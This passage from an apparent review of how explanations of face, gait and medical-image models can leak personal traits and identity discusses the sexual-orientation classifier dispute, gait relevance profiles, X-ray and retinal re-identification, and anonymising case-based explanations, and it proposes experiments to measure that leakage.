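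The total of 74 should be discounted somewhat. The 113 attributes are the 40 labels of CelebA plus the 73 of LFW (Labeled Faces in the Wild, another collection of photographs of public figures), so traits that appear in both are counted twice. The categories are also based on the results of the better of the two networks. ArcFace did much worse on LFW, including on ethnicity. Terhörst and colleagues put this down to more complex patterns in its templates and too little training data. They had also removed about half of the LFW labels as unreliable, which left clearer cases than a real system would have to process. However, the templates may still contain attributes that their classifier failed to predict.

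A template can encode a beard without the beard affecting a match. In *MAAD-Face*, Terhörst, Fährmann and colleagues (2020) come closer to testing which traits affect matches, using 3.3 million photographs of more than 9,000 people, labelled for 47 attributes. They trained a simple linear model to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, based only on whether each attribute appeared in both, one or neither. Shared attributes generally supported a match, and differing ones supported a non-match. Gender had the most weight. Hairstyle, hair colour and beards also mattered a good deal, as did bushy eyebrows, big lips and a pointy nose. Glasses in both pictures strongly supported a match, while their absence from both had almost no effect, perhaps because few people wear glasses but those who do wear them all the time.

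The team treats this ranking as only an indication, since it depends on how common each label is and on the linear model. That model was also never given face images, so it shows which traits help to distinguish people, but not which ones a deep network uses. If deep networks do use the same traits, an accurate written explanation will often have to mention gender, hair or a beard.

### The dispute over sexual orientation

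In 2018 Yilun Wang and Stanford's Michal Kosinski published a study of a classifier that predicted sexual orientation from photographs. They passed 35,326 pictures of white people from a US dating website through VGG Face, a face recognition network, and trained the classifier on the resulting numbers. Given one picture each of a gay man and a straight man, the classifier picked out the gay man 81% of the time. The rate for women was 71%. With five pictures of each person, the rates rose to 91% for men and 83% for women. Human judges shown single pictures were right 61% of the time for men and 54% for women, according to Leuner's *A Replication Study* (2019).

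The argument that followed was mostly about what the classifier had picked up. In *Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation*, a reply to critics with the same title as the study, Kosinski and Wang point to heatmaps that are red over the face and blue over the background. They also trained classifiers on the positions of facial features. The outline of the face alone gave an accuracy of more than 70% for men and more than 60% for women. *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* describes another network that estimated how likely each face was to be female, which the two researchers used as a measure of femininity. They concluded that gay people's faces tend to be less typical of their sex, and noted that this fits a theory about hormones before birth.

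In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Agüera y Arcas, Todorov and Mitchell proposed a simpler account. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes/no questions about their appearance and habits. Straight women wore more eyeshadow than lesbians, gay men and women wore glasses more often than straight people, and young straight men were more likely to have beards or moustaches. Given one lesbian and one straight woman, a rule based only on eyeshadow would pick out the lesbian 63% of the time. Adding six questions, about makeup, lipstick, long hair, short hair, liking how one looks in glasses and working outdoors, raised this to 70%, about the same as the classifier's 71%.

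They attributed the differences in facial shape to camera angle. A selfie taken from slightly below makes the chin look larger and the nose shorter, and they suspect that straight men hold the camera lower. If so, even a bare outline of the face contains information about how people photograph themselves.

The survey shows that presentation could explain the result for women, but it doesn't show that the classifier used presentation. The respondents answered questions but sent no photographs, and the essay gives no comparable figure for men, on whom the classifier did better. The heatmaps can't confirm Kosinski and Wang's view either, because eyeshadow, glasses, beards and bone structure all lie in the red area. Kosinski and Wang also argue that a network trained to recognise the same person across pictures concentrates on fixed features. Two findings weaken this argument. In the template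 study by Terhörst and colleagues, makeup, beards and glasses were among the easiest attributes to predict. In a test cited by Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, VGG Face's output distinguished a happy expression from a neutral one 92% of the time.

Later experiments support parts of both accounts. Leuner repeated the study with 20,910 pictures from dating websites and reached 68% for men and 77% for women. Pictures blurred until little more than the main colours remained still gave 63% and 72%. But head angle was not correlated with orientation in these pictures, and the models still worked after Leuner controlled for facial hair and glasses. The predictions also stayed the same across portraits that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had taken of themselves with different makeup, glasses, facial hair and camera angles, though this test used only a handful of portraits. Leuner leaves open how much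 the predictions depend on the shape of the face.

Dawei Wang (2022), in *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation*, covered more and more of each picture until only a thin border of background remained. That border still predicted orientation better than chance, and so did three numbers giving the average brightness of the colours. Kosinski and Wang's classifier may well have ignored the background, as their heatmaps indicate. A heatmap shows only which parts of a picture one model used, so a region marked blue, meaning unused, can still contain information for another model.

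A good part of the signal clearly comes from how people present themselves and how they are photographed. It is unresolved whether facial shape adds anything. Kosinski and Wang accept that grooming differs, but argue that the threat to privacy would remain even if grooming explained the whole signal. They are right, because a person is no safer if their employer guesses their sexual orientation from their glasses rather than their jaw.

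### Exposing a person and exposing a stereotype

Suppose a face classifier labels a woman as lesbian and lists short hair, glasses and no eyeshadow as its reasons. (EU law now largely bans this use of biometrics.) These reasons help her by showing that the model relied on a stereotype, which she can dispute. An ordinary heatmap would help her less, because it could highlight the area around the eyes for either eyeshadow or eye shape. But if a hostile relative finds the report, the named cues can make a guess look like evidence. An auditor can look for the same stereotype in totals over many people, without reading individual reports.

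In this example, the label has already revealed the guess about her orientation, so naming the cues mainly makes the guess more credible. A face match result contains nothing about orientation, but a written explanation of the match that mentions makeup, lipstick and hair length answers several of the questions in the critics' seven-question rule.

A guess made that way would often be wrong. In an example from Kosinski and Wang, their stronger five-picture classifier scored 1,000 men, 70 of them gay. Of the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 were gay and 53 straight. Leuner reports that Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018) also object, in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, that such a classifier is of little use on the general population because gay people are a minority. Even a wrong guess can put someone in danger. Leuner counts at least eight countries where homosexuality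 or homosexual acts can carry the death penalty.

No published study appears to have measured how much a face-match explanation reveals about a person's traits beyond what the match result reveals. Researchers have tested other properties of these explanations. Lu and Ebrahimi count how many pixels they must remove or add before the decision changes, and Hannan and colleagues compare their model's wording with reference texts. A direct test would give one group of readers only the match result and another group the result and the explanation, withhold the photographs from both, and count how many traits each group got right.

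How much an explanation reveals would depend on what else the reader has. Someone with stolen FaceNet templates could already detect a beard with roughly 92% balanced accuracy, so an explanation that mentions the beard would add little. Nearly everything in a written description of the two faces would be new to a reader who has only the words "no match".

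## Relevance profiles that single out a person's walk

An explanation of a gait-recognition model can single out details that few people notice, such as how someone's ankle stretches at the end of a step. In a 2019 study, Horst and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) to find which moments of the stride identified each of the 57 walkers. They call the result an individual's gait signature, and they think it might also point to a health problem.

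### Twenty walks per person

The 29 women and 28 men had an average age of 23 and no injuries or gait disorders. Each walked barefoot along a 10-metre path 20 times in a single session. Two force plates measured the ground reaction forces, which show how hard each foot pushed downwards, sideways, and forwards or backwards. Ten infrared cameras followed 62 markers on the body, and software used them to calculate the joint angles. The researchers kept one stride per walk and converted every curve to 101 points, so that fast and slow strides had the same length.

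Each model took either the forces or the angles as input and predicted who was walking. Each round used about 16 walks per person for training, two more to determine when to stop training, and the last two for testing. Random guessing would be correct 1.8% of the time. The table gives the average accuracy for six of the models.

| Model | Ground reaction forces | Leg joint angles, all directions | Leg joint angles, bending and stretching only |
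|---|---|---|---|
| Linear support vector machine | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Linear network | 95.4% | 100.0% | 91.5% |
| Fully connected network, 64 units per layer | 88.3% | 99.9% | 68.5% |
| Fully connected network, 1,024 units per layer | 98.8% | 100.0% | 96.5% |
| Convolutional network CNN-A | 99.1% | 99.9% | 92.0% |
| Convolutional network CNN-C3 | 99.2% | 100.0% | 97.0% |

The support vector machine did best, although it only multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. So identifying these walkers did not require a deep network. Horst and colleagues favour deep networks partly because random noise in the data quickly ruined the linear network's predictions, but the support vector machine withstood noise about as well as the best deep networks.

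The conditions were also easy, because every test walk came from the same session as the training walks. If an assessor placed a knee marker slightly too high, it presumably stayed there for all 20 walks, and a model could have learned to identify the person partly by the misplacement. Misplaced markers can't explain the results for forces, which don't depend on markers.

### Reading the profile of subject 6

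A relevance profile is the LRP map of a stride. Positive values supported the identification, and negative values counted against it. Horst and colleagues calculated profiles only for the correct person and drew them as colours on that person's curves.

For subject 6, the joint-angle profile highlights the stretching of both ankles late in the stance phase, the part of a stride when the foot is on the ground. It also highlights the bending of the right knee and hip as the foot lands. The force profile is strongest for the vertical force late in stance, on both sides. Both profiles therefore indicate that subject 6 pushes off in a distinctive way.

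For other people, relevance peaks at other points in the walk. For subject 21, it is highest in the sideways force about 10% of the way through the stride, and for subject 37, in the bending of the ankle while the foot is in the air. Subjects 55 and 57 both have their strongest relevance in the vertical force about 10% of the way through stance. A short summary of the profile could not distinguish these two, though the full profile of several hundred numbers might.

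Horst and colleagues call the profile a signature because, for a given person, the same features were mostly relevant across models and the profile changed little from walk to walk. They measured the variation between walks with the coefficient of variation, which compares the scatter of the relevance values with their typical size. On force data, it was 0.30 for CNN-A and 0.31 for the support vector machine, but 4.31 for the linear network, whose profiles were mostly scatter. A signature must also differ from everyone else's, which they illustrate with examples but do not measure.

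### From a signature to a symptom

Horst and colleagues write that Subject 6's unusual push-off might reflect good coordination, but could also be an early sign of current or future complaints. They suggest that a therapist might strengthen the muscles that stretch the ankle or reduce the forces with shoes or insoles. An explanation of how a model recognized someone can therefore also be a starting point for treatment. An employer that used gait recognition at the door and kept the explanations for audits would have information about how each employee's ankles work.

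The evidence for the medical reading is thin. All 57 people were healthy, and the researchers did not test whether any feature of a profile predicted an illness. Relevance also depends on the comparison group. A person with a slight limp would stand out among healthy students, but in a group of patients with the same limp, the model would have to identify them by something else. And a reader who sees high relevance at push-off needs the curve or the model to tell whether the ankle stretches too much or too little.

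The link to health is closer when the model is designed to detect disease. *Interpretable deep learning for the remote characterisation of ambulation in multiple sclerosis* applies LRP to walks recorded by smartphone to highlight the moments the model used as evidence about the illness. *Digital wearable insole-based identification of knee arthropathies and gait signatures* uses the same sensor-insole recordings to detect knee disease and to tell individuals apart.

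### What runners share and what sets them apart

Later studies of runners left more time between recordings and looked more closely at which movements identify people. Hoitz, von Tscharner and colleagues (2021), in *Individuality decoded by running patterns*, recorded 50 novice runners on two days eight weeks apart. A network trained on the first day identified 96.1% of the strides from the second, even though the runners had followed an exercise programme in between. It recognised two of the runners less than 60% of the time.

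Averaged over all the runners, relevance was highest for sideways and rotating movements of the hip, sideways movement of the knee, rolling of the ankle and the sideways force on the ground. It was also higher in the first 30% of stance. Each stride was represented by 1,200 numbers. When Hoitz and colleagues kept only the 200 most relevant and set the rest to zero, accuracy in identifying runners was still 72%, but it took all 1,200 to reach 96%, so the less relevant numbers also helped.

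In *Isolating the Unique and Generic Movement Characteristics of Highly Trained Runners* (2021), Hoitz, Fraeulin and colleagues tested how far individual features can be separated from shared ones. They fitted 20 male triathletes with 17 motion sensors. Their network needed only ten step cycles per athlete for training, and it made no mistakes identifying them on a run that followed 90 minutes of cycling. The researchers then described each step using only the most relevant or only the least relevant numbers, and compressed the description to a point in three-dimensional space, so that each athlete's steps formed a cloud.

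The researchers expected the clouds to be separate with the most relevant numbers and indistinguishable with the least relevant. They rejected the first hypothesis because the clouds still overlapped a little with the most relevant numbers. With the least relevant, the average overlap never exceeded 60%, so even the most "generic" movements differed somewhat between people. Deleting the most relevant parts of a recording to anonymise it would therefore leave identifying information behind.

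The two studies differ on which movements distinguish one person from another. In the triathletes, these were mainly forward and backward bending of the spine and legs in the middle of the stance and swing phases. In the novices, such bending mattered less than sideways and rotating movement. The results are hard to compare because the athletes were more alike and the sensors covered more joints. But they suggest that a profile describes how a person differs from a particular group, as measured by particular equipment.

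Footwear also affects recognition. In *Identification of subject-specific responses to footwear during running* (Horst, Hoitz and colleagues, 2023), 30 men ran barefoot and in three standard shoes. When a support vector machine had to recognise a runner in footwear missing from its training data, median accuracy was 80%, though accuracy was only 40–50% for a few runners. With the most difficult shoe, the rate fell to 63%.

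### Whether a profile identifies anyone without the recording

All these accuracy figures are for models that received the movement data. The researchers did not test whether a stranger could identify someone from the relevance values alone, so that remains an open question. The 2019 figures show the movement data along with the relevance profiles, because the colours lie on the walker's own curves.

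If the model is linear, someone who has it could probably identify a person from their relevance profile. LRP multiplies each input by its weight, as in the example with three inputs, but here each person has a separate set of weights. Suppose a stride has only two points, with values (0.5, 0.8), and the weights are (2, 1) for Anna and (0.5, 2) for Ben. The same stride gives the profile (1.0, 0.8) when explained as Anna and (0.25, 1.6) when explained as Ben, because their weights differ.

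An insider who finds the unnamed profile (1.0, 0.8) can divide it by each person's weights in turn. Anna's weights give (0.5, 0.8), a possible stride. Ben's give (2.0, 0.4), which is impossible if the data always lie between −1 and 1, as they did in the 2019 study. With hundreds of points, this check should rule out nearly all the wrong names. The method would work on the support vector machine, the most accurate model in the study, but not directly on a deep network.

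A stranger without the model would need something to compare the profile with, such as other profiles from the same system. The risk arises only when the report has no name on it, because in a report that already identifies the walker as "subject 6", the profile reveals nothing more about who the walker is. It therefore applies to case reports, research data and audit files from which someone has removed the names, believing this makes them anonymous.

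### An experiment that would test it

The test needs people who walked on at least two separate days. A first attempt could use the data from the 50 novice runners, which are public, as is the analysis code. A larger test could use *MultiGait* (2026), which is releasing raw recordings of 183 people from several sessions to researchers who request access. That is enough people to leave some out of the model's training data. Recognising those people requires a model that produces an embedding, and *Explainable gait recognition with prototyping encoder–decoder* describes how to calculate LRP maps for each number in an embedding.

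The experimenter would release profiles from the second day without names or curves, and the attacker would try to match them to named profiles from the first day. *The kinectome* offers a simple method, which it used on maps of how body parts move together. It correlated each person's map from one recording with everyone's maps from another, then compared the person's similarity to themselves with their similarity to others. With relevance profiles, the experimenter would count how often the best match is the right person.

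Four versions of the attack would separate the possible sources of a leak:

| What the attacker gets from the second day | What the success rate measures |
|---|---|
| The decision without the name, such as "accepted", and its score | The baseline |
| The same, plus the profile for the recognised person | The whole leak, including that person's weights in the model |
| The same, plus a profile for one output that is the same for everyone, such as walking speed | What the profile reveals about the walk itself |
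| The raw recording | Roughly the most one could expect |

The marginal leakage is the second rate minus the first. The third version is needed because, as with Anna and Ben, the second version could succeed even if everyone walked identically.

Correlation is a weak attack, so the experimenter should also train a network to match profiles, using people who are not in the test. *MIRAGE* (2026) shows how effective a trained attacker can be. Its software alters motion recordings to hide identity, but an attacker trained on the altered recordings still picked the right person out of 40 up to 49.3% of the time, compared with 2.5% by chance. Such an attacker might succeed even with an inaccurate profile. *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) matched speakers by traits that software had guessed from their voices. Matching worked better against other guessed traits than against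 the speakers' true traits, apparently because the software repeated its mistakes.

Testing within one session would exaggerate the risk. *Identifying individuals from their brain natural frequency fingerprints* reports that maps of brain rhythms identified people with over 95% accuracy when the two maps came from halves of the same recording, but with 74% accuracy when they came from separate recordings. Duncanson, Horst and colleagues (2024), in *Modelling individual variation in human walking gait across populations and walking conditions*, warn that findings from a single data set may reflect the people in it, so the test should be repeated on another.

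The number of candidates also matters. In *SoK: Motion Data Privacy in Extended Reality*, Ibragimov, Vasina and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 papers on virtual and augmented reality and found that tests of protective measures used between four and 56,082 people. They recommend reporting results for several group sizes.

### Tests that come close

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published such an experiment for gait, gaze, typing, brain signals or virtual-reality motion. *Lensless Gaze Is Not Private by Default* (2026) audits an eye-tracking system's images, internal representations and gaze estimates for identity information. *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models* (2026) searches for identity layer by layer in models of brain signals, but neither paper tests attribution maps. *Functional fingerprinting for the developing brain using deep metric learning* calculates which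 brain regions contribute most to identifying a person, but uses the result to study the brain.

The gap exists partly because the two fields define an attack differently. In the virtual-reality papers that Ibragimov and colleagues reviewed, attackers obtain the motion data itself, from the headset, a live session or a stored recording. Oksuz and colleagues reviewed attacks that use explanations, but they treat re-identification as a related problem and leave it out of their main comparison. One of their 25 studies involves brain signals, but it tests whether a recording was in the training data.

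## Heatmaps on X-rays and retinal photographs

Researchers have trained neural networks to infer identity, age, sex, smoking and race from medical scans, then used heatmaps to look for the part of the scan that holds the information. Most measure success by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model scores a random person with the trait higher than a random person without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect model gives 1.

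### Two X-rays of the same patient

Packhäuser, Gündel and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning-based Patient Re-identification Is able to Exploit the Biometric Nature*, trained a network to decide whether two chest X-rays came from the same patient. They used ChestX-ray14, a public collection of 112,120 X-rays from 30,805 patients, whose names the publisher had replaced with numbers. Two identical copies of an image network each turned one X-ray into 128 numbers, and a final layer converted the differences between the two lists into a single score. In half of the 800,000 training pairs, both X-rays came from the same patient. No patient appeared in both the training and the test data, so the network could not succeed by memorising patients.

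On 100,000 test pairs, the AUC was 0.994 and the network was right 95.55% of the time. It missed 3,566 of the 50,000 true pairs and wrongly matched 889 of the 50,000 pairs from different people, or 1.8%. At that rate, someone who compared one X-ray with those of 30,000 strangers would get about 530 false matches. A second network, which ranks a whole collection by similarity, suits such a search better. Its top match was the right patient 99.6% of the time if the patient had another X-ray in the collection. On X-rays from Stanford, which it had not seen in training, the rate was 94.4%. According to *Keyed Nonlinear Transform* (2026), Macpherson and colleagues later reached 97.6% on a collection of more than a million X-rays.

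The network also matches X-rays taken years apart fairly well. The version that missed the fewest pairs from the same patient recognised 97% of those taken less than a year apart and 86% of those taken twelve years apart. A new disease in the later scan made almost no difference. To identify a patient in the public collection, an attacker still needs an X-ray of a known person, for instance from a stolen CD. A match then links that person to the diagnoses in the collection.

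### Ribs, collarbones and breast tissue

Packhäuser and colleagues show Grad-CAM maps for six pairs of X-rays. The maps highlight ribs, collarbones and the outlines of the lungs, heart and breasts. The researchers conclude that the decision is based on anatomy, especially the shape of the lungs and ribs.

The maps are weak evidence for this conclusion, though it is plausible. They come from the network's first convolutional layer and an intermediate one, whereas Grad-CAM normally uses the last. Filters in a first layer respond mainly to edges, and most edges in a chest X-ray belong to bones and organs, so a map from that layer might trace the skeleton whatever the network was trained to do. The researchers did not cover the ribs to see whether matching failed, but they did test whether the network relied on foreign objects, such as surgical clips. It was right for 98.0% of pairs in a small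 set of X-rays with visible objects and 98.6% in a set without them, so it did not need the objects.

A network that recognises sex gives a simpler example of a map that highlights the relevant anatomy. In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) trained a network that recognised female patients almost perfectly. In the pair of Grad-CAM maps they show, the woman's map emphasises the breast tissue and shoulder blades more than the man's does.

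Even when a map highlights a clear location, it may be uncertain why the network used it. The same team predicted patients' health insurance with an AUC of 0.70, and the map highlighted the edges of bones and joints. They suggested that the network was using signs of age, which fits the highlighted joints but isn't confirmed by them. In *Algorithms Trained on Normal Chest X-rays Can Predict Health Insurance Types*, Chen, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) got similar AUCs of about 0.70 and 0.68 from X-rays without disease, but they think that age, race and sex are unlikely to explain the result.

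### What eye doctors saw in the maps

A retinal photograph shows the back of the eye, including its blood vessels and the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. In *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning*, Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues (2017) trained networks on retinal photographs from 284,335 patients. For 12,026 other people from UK Biobank, a large British health study, the predicted age was off by 3.26 years on average, compared with 7.06 years for always guessing the mean age. The AUC was 0.97 for sex and 0.71 for smoking.

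To make the heatmaps, the team trained separate, smaller networks with soft attention, a component that gives each region of the picture a weight, and mapped those weights. Three eye doctors looked at 100 maps for each trait and ticked the features that each map highlighted, without knowing which trait it was for. The table shows their judgements alongside the performance of the main networks. R² is the share of the variation between people that a prediction accounts for.

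| Trait | Performance of the main network | Maps highlighting vessels | Maps highlighting the optic disc | Maps highlighting nothing specific |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | R² 0.74 | 95% | 33% | 38% |
| Sex | AUC 0.97 | 71% | 78% | 50% |
| Smoking | AUC 0.71 | 91% | 25% | 38% |
| Long-term blood sugar | R² 0.09 | 78% | 32% | 46% |
| Systolic blood pressure | R² 0.36 | 98% | 14% | 54% |
| Diastolic blood pressure | R² 0.32 | 29% | 5% | 97% |
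| Body mass index | R² 0.13 | 1% | 6% | 99% |

The maps for sex are the most interesting, because they highlight the optic disc for a trait that doctors did not know they could read from the eye. The maps for age, smoking and systolic blood pressure all highlight the blood vessels, so someone who found one of them without a label could not tell which trait it explained.

A clear map also does not mean that the network predicts the trait well. The networks predicted systolic and diastolic blood pressure about equally well, yet nearly all the systolic maps highlighted vessels and nearly all the diastolic maps highlighted nothing in particular. Most blood sugar maps highlighted vessels, although the prediction was barely better than guessing the average. The mismatch may be partly because the maps came from smaller networks, which were less accurate than the main ones and may have used different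 features.

### Race without a location

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues trained networks to predict whether patients had described themselves as Asian, Black or White. The AUC was between 0.91 and 0.99 on chest X-rays, including those from hospitals that had supplied no training data. For Black and White patients, it was 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists do no better than chance at this task, according to the *Summary of the National Cancer Institute 2023 Virtual Workshop*.

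Gichoya and colleagues first looked for an ordinary explanation. Body mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and the patients' diagnoses reached at most 0.61. A model that combined age, sex, disease and build reached 0.65. They then degraded the X-rays to find out when the signal would disappear:

| Change to the X-rays | AUC for race |
|---|---|
| Brightest pixels clipped, to remove information about bone density | 0.96 and 0.95 for Black patients in two collections |
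| Reduced to 160 × 160 pixels | Above 0.95 |
| Random noise added | 0.74 to 0.80 |
| Blurred | 0.64 to 0.72 |
| Reduced to 4 × 4 pixels | Still better than chance |

The researchers also filtered out everything except fine detail. The radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays, but networks trained on them still predicted race well.

Heatmaps did not help the researchers find the cue. In *Reading Race*, an earlier version of the same study, Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) report that five radiologists examined Grad-CAM maps from randomly chosen cases and found no anatomical structure that stood out consistently. The radiologists gave a general impression and did not make blinded counts like those Poplin and colleagues collected. The team then covered the highlighted areas and tested the network again. The published version reports that the AUC fell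 but remained at 0.67 or higher.

That fall suggests that the maps marked areas that mattered to the network. It is hard to say how much those areas mattered, because the rectangle used to cover them was large enough to enclose every highlighted pixel and so also hid areas that the map had not marked. The network had also not been trained on X-rays with rectangles over them, and this alone could have lowered its accuracy.

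### Why a correct map can be uninformative

Many parts of an X-ray contain much the same information about race. In the 2021 version, the team divided each X-ray into a 3 × 3 grid, trained a network with one square removed from every image, and repeated this for each square. The AUC for White patients was 0.90 or 0.91 whichever square was missing. Networks trained on a single square reached 0.81 to 0.88 for the top two rows and 0.60 to 0.75 for the bottom row.

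Redundancy can defeat an attribution map even if the software works perfectly. Suppose each of the nine squares has a value $x_i$ of 1 if it contains the signal and 0 if it does not, and the model detects the trait when at least one square contains it:

$$f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2, \dots, x_9)$$

The score is 1 for a patient with the signal in all nine squares. Occlusion blanks out one square at a time, and the score stays at 1 because the other eight still contain the signal. Every square therefore gets an attribution of 0, although the model's decision depends entirely on the signal. Shapley values divide the score equally among the squares, giving each 1/9. That map is correct, but it is the same colour everywhere, so it would not help a radiologist find the source of the prediction.

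A heatmap is organised by location, so it also can't identify a cue that a network takes from the whole X-ray, such as overall brightness or a fine texture that runs throughout the image.

### Whether a disease model uses the trait

The trait maps described so far explain networks trained to predict the trait itself, whereas heatmaps in hospital software explain predictions of disease. Such software may still encode the trait. Banerjee and colleagues took a network trained to detect disease in chest X-rays and trained only a new final layer to predict race, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. It reached an AUC of 0.80 to 0.86. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) also used simple classifiers to read age, race and sex from the output of newer networks, including RAD-DINO, which learned from X-rays without labels.

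A model can encode a trait without using it to make a diagnosis. *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) describes earlier work in which disease models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs. If learning to diagnose had led the disease models to rely on race, one would expect them to encode it more strongly than that network did.

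A blank heatmap can't settle whether a particular model uses race, because the model could rely on cues spread throughout the image without producing a visible pattern. Gichoya and colleagues warn that radiologists would have no way to tell if a model used race to misdiagnose Black patients. They recommend comparing a model's performance across race, sex and age groups, which requires no heatmap.

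Researchers can also remove the trait and see what changes. Askari and Golnari used a mathematical procedure to erase most of the readily accessible information about age, race and sex from a network's output, then trained disease classifiers on what was left. Sick patients in some age groups had been more likely than others to be labelled healthy, and erasing the information narrowed these gaps. The original classifiers had therefore probably used something related to age. That need not be a fault, since many diseases become more common with age. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) tries to distinguish models that use age as a shortcut from models that use biological changes shared by ageing and disease.

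### The scan under the heatmap

Medical heatmaps, like those for faces, usually lie over the picture they explain, and the scan underneath may disclose far more than the colours.

A retinal photograph can identify a patient when it is matched to earlier photographs of the same eye. Vargas Quiros, Bontempi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust retinal identity matching for patient identity verification and retrieval*, built a system to find retinal photographs filed under the wrong patient. Given a new photograph, it searched earlier ones from thousands of eyes. It ranked the correct eye first 99.7% of the time in a Dutch study that has followed people for up to 32 years, and 97.2% and 97.6% of the time in a British and an American collection that it had not trained on. The team had removed near-duplicates, meaning photographs of the same part of the eye from the same visit and camera. Critics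 had suggested that such photographs explained an earlier study's success.

Removing obvious identifiers from a scan does not always prevent re-identification. *Quantifying privacy risks in foundation model representations of brain MRI* (2026) cites a test of software that deletes the face from brain scans. An attack that compared the brains themselves still identified people 66–73% of the time. In *Revealing Eye-dentity* (2026), Seibel, Brügge and colleagues used general-purpose networks, without retraining them, to study re-identification from cross-sectional retinal scans taken on the same device and on different devices. Rui Santos and colleagues argue in a 2026 commentary that several factors limit re-identification in practice and that safeguards could reduce the risk further, as reported in AuntMinnie's *Researchers optimistic on healthcare AI privacy risk fixes*.

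The heatmap's colours hide part of the scan, but probably not enough to protect the patient. Race remained detectable when Gichoya and colleagues covered whole regions of the scans, and according to the workshop summary, recognition even works on photographs of a displayed scan. A small picture in a report could also be enough to match it to a patient. When Packhäuser and colleagues reduced their X-rays to 224 × 224 pixels, the top match was still the right patient 97.6% of the time. They did not test X-rays with a heatmap on top.

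A heatmap laid over an X-ray reveals almost no additional personal information to a radiologist who already has the scan. But an insurer who would otherwise have received only the words "pneumonia likely" also gets the X-ray, which can reveal the patient's sex and approximate age and may match other records. Nearly all of this information comes from the scan rather than the heatmap, so the hospital could avoid disclosing it by sending the heatmap on a blank background or naming the region, such as "lower left lung".

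A heatmap on a blank background may still reveal personal information. A coarse Grad-CAM map with one bright patch over a lung probably reveals little beyond the diagnosis, but the first-layer maps by Packhäuser and colleagues trace the ribs and collarbones in enough detail to serve as a rough X-ray. Even coarse maps are not automatically safe. A 4 × 4 X-ray was enough to predict race better than chance, although its 16 numbers were brightness values rather than attributions.

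Neither Packhäuser, Poplin, Gichoya nor their colleagues tried to predict a trait from the maps alone, so the size of this leak is unknown.

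## Other patients' images used as explanations

A heatmap on an X-ray mainly exposes the patient in the X-ray, whereas a case-based explanation exposes the earlier patient whose scan it shows.

### Why a doctor may prefer an earlier case

A heatmap shows where a model found something, but not whether it looks like disease. Latorre, Petrychenko and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Case-based Interpretability for Medical Federated Learning*, point out that radiologists who are unsure about a scan usually look for past cases to compare it with. Software can do this search using the list of numbers $F(x)$ that a classifier computes from the scan $x$ just before making its decision. The software picks the earlier scans $s$ with the smallest distance $\lVert F(x)-F(s)\rVert$. Since the classifier learned to diagnose, scans with similar lists should share signs of disease, not just posture or build.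 Silva, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *Computer-aided diagnosis through medical image retrieval in radiology*, argue that such examples could help overworked radiologists.

*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians judged explanations. In several, explanations that used examples or named concepts were associated with better results on objective measures and better opinions of the system. Attribution maps more often improved opinions, and their effect on decisions is less clear. The review calls this evidence fragile and rates every study with fewer than ten clinicians at high risk of bias.

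The decision alone reveals nothing about the earlier patient, so everything a reader learns about them from the explanation, including their diagnosis, is marginal leakage. Deleting their name is not enough to protect their identity, because neural networks can match X-rays of the same person. A radiologist at the same hospital may already have access to the earlier scan, but a patient disputing a diagnosis or a doctor at another hospital does not.

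### Three requirements for an anonymous example

Montenegro, Silva and Cardoso (2021), in *Towards Privacy-preserving Explanations in Medical Image Analysis*, set three requirements for an altered image. People must still be able to understand it (intelligibility), it must not reveal the patient's identity (privacy), and it must keep the signs of disease that made the case relevant (explanatory evidence).

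Existing methods were tested on 1,795 iris photographs of patients with various eye conditions. One network, trained on unaltered pictures, was used to recognise the patient, and another was used to detect glaucoma. The table gives some of the results.

| Version of the pictures | Original patient recognised | Other patients used in the picture recognised | Glaucoma judged correctly | F1 for glaucoma |
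|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 90.0% | – | 93.2% | 0.88 |
| Slightly blurred | 69.4% | – | 93.2% | 0.88 |
| Heavily blurred | 19.4% | – | 75.6% | 0.33 |
| Average of 12 patients | 0.9% | 15.3% | 77.1% | 0.33 |
| Face anonymiser, random replacement | 0.5% | 74.7% | 79.2% | 0.62 |
| Face anonymiser, replacement with a different diagnosis | 0.7% | 60.3% | 65.1% | 0.48 |

Only 425 of the pictures show glaucoma, so always answering "no glaucoma" would be right about 76% of the time. Heavy blurring therefore left the glaucoma network with almost no useful information. Yet the other network still recognised 19.4% of patients, compared with less than 1% by guessing. Blurring weakens the details that show the disease as well as those that identify the patient. An attacker who trained on blurred pictures would probably recognise more patients.

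The face anonymiser was PPRL-VGAN, a network for changing a face while keeping its expression. It hides the original patient by substituting the identity of another real patient, who is then recognisable about three times in four. It also tends to lose the signs of glaucoma. Montenegro and colleagues suggest this is because most patients in a medical collection have pictures of only one condition, which makes it hard to tell which details belong to the patient and which to the disease. Face collections show the same person with different expressions, so a network can learn to separate the person from the expression.

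An anonymised image can keep its correct label and still lose the details that made it useful as an explanation. Suppose a model detects a little fluid beside the left lung and shows the doctor an image from an earlier patient with the same problem. If the anonymised version shows a lot of fluid on the right, a classifier may still label it "fluid", but the doctor can no longer see why the two cases were similar.

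### Separating the patient from the disease

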